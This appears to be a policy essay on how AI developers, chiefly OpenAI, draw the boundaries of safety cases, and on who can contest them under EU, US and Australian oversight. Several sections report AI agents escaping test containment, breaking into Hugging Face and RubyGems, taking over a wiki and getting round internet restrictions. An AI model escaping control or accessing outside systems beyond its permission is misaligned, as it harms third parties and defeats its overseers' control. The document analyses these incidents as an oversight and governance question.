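|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | "All of humanity", through the company's mission | Whether those who gain are also those who bear the risk |
| 2. Purpose | To meet legal duties and manage severe risks | Harms too small to be "systemic", except as incidents |
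| 3. Measure of improvement | Whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" | How likely a severe harm may be before it is unacceptable |
| 4. Decision-maker | Executives and an internal advisory group propose changes, the legal team runs the process, and two boards oversee it | Any outsider who can propose or block a change |
| 5. Resources | Tests, safeguards, monitoring, and the choice not to deploy | Means for affected people to make their own assessment |
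| 6. Decision environment | Laws, and classified knowledge about nuclear weapons | Which decisions the company should not control |
| 7. Expert | Staff, and outside experts and others whom it "may" consult | Any duty to consult them |
| 8. Expertise | Tests, research, attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave, and monitoring | What non-users know about a model's effects |
| 9. Guarantor | Safety margins, layers of safeguards, internal review | Any compulsory independent check on the decision to accept a risk |
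| 10. Witness | Nothing | Who speaks for people who never use the model |
| 11. Emancipation | Users, regulators and the press can report incidents | How anyone could dispute the risk list or a decision to deploy |
| 12. Worldview | AI brings "significant benefits", and safeguards can keep its risks acceptable | How to answer people who think nobody should build such models |

OpenAI is fairly detailed about how it knows what a model can do. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. It says much less about people outside the company. It says it "may" seek outside views, but doesn't commit to doing so.

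Some of the omissions have innocent explanations. A company writing for a regulator answers the regulator's questions, and the Preparedness Framework gives more detail about who decides. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement still includes no witness to speak for people who are affected by the decisions but not involved in making them.

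### Harm that came from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents escaped the controls meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relays OpenAI's account that the agents reached the internet and accessed limited private data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, they did it to solve a test question. Hugging Face had no say in the test, so it was affected without being involved.

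More cases became public over the following weeks. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

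OpenAI's frameworks partly cover training. The 2025 framework required security controls for "High" models during development, but the full set of safeguards only before release. "Critical" models needed safeguards during development too. The 2026 framework includes harm from development in its definition of systemic risk and lists evasion of a developer's controls under loss of control. But OpenAI applies its assessment process to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases".

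In 2025 OpenAI had also foreseen that a capable model might get around a sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. The company described this as a danger to its own ability to track and reduce other risks. In that description it did not mention outside companies whose computers the model might reach.

Safety cases were also limited by severity. The intrusion into Hugging Face seems to have done far less than $1 billion in damage. Even a safety case that covered the test could have truthfully stated that the test created no risk of catastrophe on this scale, and the intrusion would still have happened.

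### A boundary moved to include training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model may use tools during training. OpenAI wants the documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings surprises that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

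The guidelines contain a good deal of internal challenge. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the steps are roughly these:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, its containment and its monitoring are adequate.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
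3. Senior leaders review the case, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

The second step is close to Churchman's advice that planners listen to their enemies, except that the critic here is a colleague. Outsiders appear only in the fifth step, after they have been affected.

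In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but thinks that following all of them still wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about how they list risks. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would extend the boundary to include attempted harm, so the company would learn about a problem before it hurt an outsider.

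In the same post he quotes Sean Heelan, who says OpenAI's default is that training must go ahead and the company will try to keep incidents down. Heelan thinks the default should be that training doesn't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that a lab which can't guarantee this is responsible for solving the problem. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it. The two positions lead to different safety cases, because in Heelan's view a benefit to OpenAI can't compensate for a break-in at another company.

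*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a boundary set by model ability. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. The levels would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques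 such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more capable without reaching the next level on this measure. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Telling principled exclusion from convenient exclusion

Every safety case leaves something out, so an omission by itself isn't evidence of bad faith. A reader can ask whether the developer stated the exclusion, gave a reason for it, made somebody else responsible for what it left out, and reconsidered the exclusion after harm occurred.

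| Exclusion by OpenAI | Stated | Reason | Responsibility | Reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, 2025 | Yes | General criteria, not applied to persuasion one by one | Other rules and teams at OpenAI | Back in 2026 in a legal framework, without tiers |
| Harm below the severity bar, 2025 | Yes | The worst risks need the most attention | OpenAI's other safety work | Lower bar in the 2026 legal framework |
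| Full safeguards during training of "High" models | Yes | Stricter rules reserved for "Critical" models | OpenAI's security controls | Yes, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| The wiki takeover, from public reports | No | Given later: not a security incident, and similar to behaviour already reported | Nobody outside | OpenAI promised reporting criteria after Reuters published the story |

The case in the third row turned out fairly well, because OpenAI changed its practice within months. The last case turned out worst, because people couldn't question an exclusion they didn't know about.

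Exclusions that assign responsibility elsewhere probably need the closest check. A developer that leaves product safety to a downstream company, such as a hospital, gives it a real task that it may be well placed to do, but the developer must also supply the information needed to do it. When OpenAI moves persuasion risk from one part of the company to another, the work may be just as good, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish a threshold or explain why a model is below it.

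A developer can also pass all four tests with a bad boundary. For example, it might openly exclude a harm, give a respectable reason and name a regulator that has no staff. The tests work best on repeated decisions. If a company's exclusions nearly always save it trouble and it reconsiders them only when a journalist asks about them, a reader has reason to distrust the next one.

### The developers' case for a narrow scope

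OpenAI says it sets a high severity bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A safety team that had to argue about every rude answer might have less time to assess the risks from biological weapons. Habli and colleagues, who want a wider scope, accept that a narrow study can provide stronger and more detailed evidence.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't predict all its uses. For example, it would have to guess how a hospital will word its instructions to the model and which nurses will check the results. A claim limited to what the developer has tested is more honest than an assurance that the model is safe everywhere.

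Competition also affects safety requirements. OpenAI says that its requirements slow its releases, and that it paused training to its own disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It argues that common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground. Its 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

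These are good reasons to divide the work rather than attempt a single document about everything. They are weaker reasons to leave out a harm that the developer causes directly. OpenAI could ask what its agents might do to other people's computers during a test without predicting how a hospital would use its model. No downstream company could have asked on its behalf, because the model hadn't reached one. Competition explains why a company might hesitate to widen its case alone, but Hugging Face had no part in the competition between laboratories and hadn't agreed to accept any harm from it.

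### Whether developers narrow the scope on purpose

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion looks the most suspicious, but a wish to avoid bad ratings doesn't explain it very well. In August 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories it tracked. Eight months later it dropped persuasion, as a company might if it wanted to avoid a "high" rating. But by early 2025 OpenAI had already rated its deep research system "medium" in all four categories, and it kept tracking cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list the same year, which suggests that OpenAI could have kept persuasion, but not that it dropped it in bad faith.

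The evidence of selective disclosure is stronger. The Business Times, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki takeover and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them. The company admitted in September that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". This matters for a safety case because past incidents are part of the evidence. If a company doesn't disclose an incident, outsiders can't ask why the case leaves it out.

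Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag an incident, but ITPro notes that technical staff decide whether to publish it. Asianet Newsable reports deadlines of six working days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer, particularly those involving third parties. The delay may be reasonable, for example to give the other company time to repair its systems, but it also means the public may wait longest to hear about incidents that hurt people outside OpenAI.

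Other decisions by OpenAI are evidence against a purely cynical reading. It published reports on six incidents that made its models look bad, paused training, and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. A company interested only in a convenient boundary would have avoided at least some of these steps.

A dated record of what a company tested, what it found and when it changed its list of risks would be better evidence of deliberate narrowing. If the company repeatedly removed risks soon after its models scored badly on them, and kept those on which its models scored well, the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence. Developers hold most of that record.

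## Who could contest the boundary of an AI safety case

A reviewer can ask whether a developer's safety case proves its claim, or whether that claim is the right one to prove. A reviewer limited to the first question couldn't object that the case leaves out internal tests, even after one of those tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists scope, objectives, arguments and evidence as the four parts of a safety case, and the developer drafts all four before a reviewer sees any. One illustrative sketch in the paper treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A model that caused an accident with 900 deaths every year would meet that objective. Under the paper's proposal, the developer has to justify the thresholds in its safety framework, so a reviewer with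 enough authority could ask where they came from.

### Evaluators and auditors

Independent evaluators can learn more about a model than almost anyone else outside the company. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators should get access to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip the evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Presumably the company is the first to judge whether either exception applies.

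Since the evaluators assess systemic risk in general, they could report a large risk that the developer left off its list. But the developer chose them, and they may hope to be chosen again. They may also have their own reasons to prefer a narrow scope. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has included model evaluators among the organisations that lost control of agents. An evaluator whose own tests have gone wrong has little reason to suggest that safety cases should cover testing.

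In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see a boundary being drawn, for example when a team decides that an internal trial needs no risk assessment. They could contest that boundary only if they were allowed to object to the decision and tell someone outside the company. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company could also end it.

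Auditors usually compare what a company does with a standard, so it matters who wrote the standard. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, she can find that it skipped a required test, but not that the framework omits a risk. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and take reports of misconduct. This would help people complain about a bad auditor, but the developer could still decide what its auditor examines.

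The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might notice that none of a company's internal controls covers harm to outsiders during training, but the company would have no legal duty to add one.

### The EU's AI Office and its scientific panel

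The European Commission's AI Office could contest the boundary without being invited to. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and the Commission can impose large fines or even bans. By early October the EU had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The Office has about 125 staff.

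The European Commission's power to question how developers test their models is disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say the Act's rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the agents' break-ins. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

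If the Commission is right, it must wait until a test has gone wrong and the effects have reached Europe before it can ask why a safety case left out testing. An English resident can object to an environmental statement before drilling starts, but nobody outside the company has a comparable chance to object to a safety case. If the agents had attacked only firms with no connection to Europe, the EU might have had no say.

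The Office's first requests covered outside testing and monitoring after release. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

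A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, helped write those questions. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from its developer. The grounds for an alert don't limit the panel to risks the developer has listed, so this is one of the few formal channels through which outsiders can object that the list is too short.

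But the panel can't do this easily. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. To obtain information from a developer, a member leading one of the panel's tasks needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members if it is full. The AI Office can still refuse, after weighing the need for the information against the protection of trade secrets. Experts receive a fee for leading or contributing to tasks that the Office requests, but not for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. They therefore have more financial incentive to answer the Office's questions than to raise new ones.

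Even so, the panel has already influenced what the Office asks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say what they had changed in their risk assessments because of the incidents. That invites them to defend the boundary they drew as well as their tests. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no alert.

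### Firms that build on a model, and employees

Suppose a small company builds a hospital assistant on a large developer's model. Under Article 89, the company may complain to the Commission that the developer broke the rules for general-purpose models. Only the most advanced models have to be assessed for systemic risks, so if the developer's model is one of them, the company could argue that the assessment omitted a systemic risk. The risk of dangerous recommendations to one patient at a time probably isn't systemic, in which case the company couldn't use this argument.

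The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons and identify themselves, although the Commission keeps complaints confidential. A firm whose only product depends on a supplier's model may still hesitate, because the supplier could guess who complained. The hospital that buys the assistant can't use the channel unless it also builds an AI system on a general-purpose AI model.

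Employees are better informed than any of these groups. They may know which risks a team discussed and dropped, and what its tests initially found. The AI Office runs an anonymous tool that lets people professionally connected to a developer, or to an organisation that uses AI, report potential violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. But an employee who thinks a lawful exclusion was unwise has no violation to report. She can object inside the company, though the people who chose the scope may also decide whether she is promoted.

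### The harmed and the public

The AI Office also has a complaint form that any person or organisation may use. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. So if an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company can't use either form to complain that the developer's risk assessment was too narrow, unless it builds on such a model itself.

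It can still write to the AI Office, talk to journalists or sue for damages under ordinary law. The EU has shelved plans for liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI developers responsible. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

A harmed organisation knows how the harm affected it, which the developer may not. Members of the public often don't know they have been exposed to a risk. Civil society groups can speak for them in the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission the views of industry, campaigners and academics. The scientific panel may also hold a hearing with stakeholders, on the public record, if at least three of its members ask the chair for one. Neither the forum nor a hearing gives outsiders the right to an answer.

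### Inquiries in Australia and the United States

Agents also attacked Australian and American sites, and in October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee held a hearing. A committee doesn't have to accept a company's definition of the subject. It can ask in public about the tests a company ran, the harms the company never considered and the people it failed to tell. However, a committee usually only produces a report with recommendations. It would also struggle to compel evidence from a foreign company's staff, and if a company declines to change its safety case, the committee depends on legislators or voters to respond.

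On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so that disclosure can't have prompted it.

The FTC can demand documents and act against deceptive claims and unfair practices. It could use its deception powers against a company that publicly called a model safe when its safety case covered much less. That would test whether the claim matched the safety case, but not whether the safety case was wide enough. The FTC's unfairness powers go further, covering practices that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which benefits don't outweigh. In principle, that could include a harm the developer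 never assessed. But the harm must be to consumers, and an inquiry needn't lead to legal action. Several American states are also investigating, according to Virkkunen.

### Comparing the channels

The table scores each contester on the criteria used earlier for environmental and chemical assessments. "Standing" means the ability to raise an objection without the developer's invitation, and "money" means the funds to prepare one. The scores are rough, especially for the embedded evaluators, because so much depends on the terms they work under.

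| Contester | Scope, or only compliance? | Standing | Information | Money | Power to change scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under the EU code | Scope, for systemic risks | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their terms | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Auditors (SB 315, the accord) | Mostly compliance | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| EU AI Office | Both, with testing in dispute | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
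| EU scientific panel | Both | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Firms that build on a model | Scope, for systemic risks | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Employees | Mostly compliance | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Harmed organisations | No formal channel for either | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| General public | No formal channel for either | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Parliamentary committee | Both | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
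| FTC | Mostly public claims | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The people with the best information mostly work for the developer or have access by its permission. Outside bodies that can act without its permission have to request that information. The scientific panel seems the best place to connect these two groups. If evaluators could send it a finding about scope without the developer's consent, the panel would have facts to base an alert on. Developers would object that this breaks the confidentiality they rely on when they let evaluators in, and some might then offer less access.

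### What a public register leaves out

Publishing more might help the public most. Canada has tried this for the government's own AI. The government released a federal AI register in November 2025, and in *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries for what each contained about the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the judgment of the staff who use it.

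Most entries in the register described the system's technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, yet the register rarely specified how those employees learn to interpret results or recognise failures. Nearly a quarter of the entries didn't specify their data practices. Many entries didn't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying or summarising documents, where errors are normal.

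The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags for travellers. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag. A traveller stopped by an officer can learn that the tool exists, but not whether a flag requires a search or only suggests one, so she doesn't know which decision to challenge. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

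They also found no entry under the name Chinook, a publicly criticized tool that the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way a critic searching for "Chinook" would find nothing.

Das and colleagues looked for discretion, training and uncertainty in a register that has no fields for them, so it was bound to do badly. They studied the entries rather than the systems, and the departments may train their staff well without recording it. But an outsider has only the entries. They noticed that Chinook was missing because they had heard of it elsewhere, and the public can find such an omission only if somebody has a second source to compare the register with.

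A developer could publish a long safety case that describes every test but leaves out who reviews alerts overnight, how many alerts that person handles and whether they have the authority to stop a training run.

### An opposing case

Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators should review a safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. That team wouldn't have to accept the developer's scope, so it could start with harm to other people's servers and work back to the model.

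Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers have already considered risk cases and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. Risk cases were also meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft that killed 14 people, recommended in 2009 that safety cases be renamed "risk cases". He found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

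A ministry can have good reasons not to replace one document with another and still benefit from reading both. The objection is stronger as a warning that AI researchers borrowed the term without its history. Nobody has shown that a second document would reveal more omissions than a good reviewer would find in the first.

The harder problem is keeping the critic independent of the company. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training already include a dissenting report, but a colleague writes it. She knows the system well, but she may be reluctant to raise objections that would delay the company's most important project. An outside team would be freer to object, but it would need access to the model, and its detailed account of how a model could cause a disaster would be dangerous if it leaked. A workable arrangement might have outsiders write the risk case under the same security rules as evaluators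 and give it directly to the regulator.

### A published list of exclusions

Developers could also publish a list of what each safety case leaves out, with the reason for each exclusion, who decided on it, and who else is responsible for the excluded harm. An entry might read, "We excluded the effects of internal tests on other companies' systems because the tests run without internet access. We will review this exclusion if any agent gets out of the test environment." A security engineer could dispute that reason without access to the model.

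The main objection is security. If a company admits that its monitoring doesn't work well in a particular language, it tells attackers which language to use. This is a good reason to show some entries only to the AI Office, but a poor reason to withhold the entry about internal tests, which would help an attacker very little. A company worried about lawsuits may be tempted to keep both kinds secret, so someone outside the company has to check what it withholds.

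A list can also be too long to be useful, like the 3,600-page railway statement, and the company can list only what it has noticed. Readers would need a way to propose an entry and get a reply, which would reveal omissions that nobody at the company had thought of.

### Paid representatives

The third proposal is to pay people to speak for those affected. A public body could collect a levy from developers and use it for grants to groups that represent interests nobody else represents, much as the Canadian government funded such groups for the Mackenzie Valley pipeline inquiry. The groups could hire experts to question the developer's experts.

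That pipeline had a route, so the inquiry knew which communities to visit. A general-purpose model may affect almost anyone, and a group that claimed to represent everyone would have a weak claim to represent any particular person. This objection is less serious for some harms. Organisations that host software and websites have a clear interest in what agents do during tests, and they could choose a representative fairly easily. A risk of biological weapons affects the whole population, which elected legislators are probably better placed to represent than a grant-funded group.

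Capture is a danger here too, because a representative who needs the grant renewed may avoid annoying whoever awards it. The EU bars members of its scientific panel from employment or contracts with AI developers that could affect their independence, and the same rule would be a sensible minimum for representatives.

The pace of model releases limits all three proposals. If a group needs four months to prepare its objections and the developer releases a new model after three, the group will always be arguing about the previous one. The group would do better to contest the developer's safety framework, perhaps once a year, because the framework's list of risks carries over from one model to the next. A quick check could then establish whether a new model, or the way the developer tests it, raises anything the list doesn't cover. The developer shouldn't do that check alone, since it would again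 be deciding which questions are worth asking.
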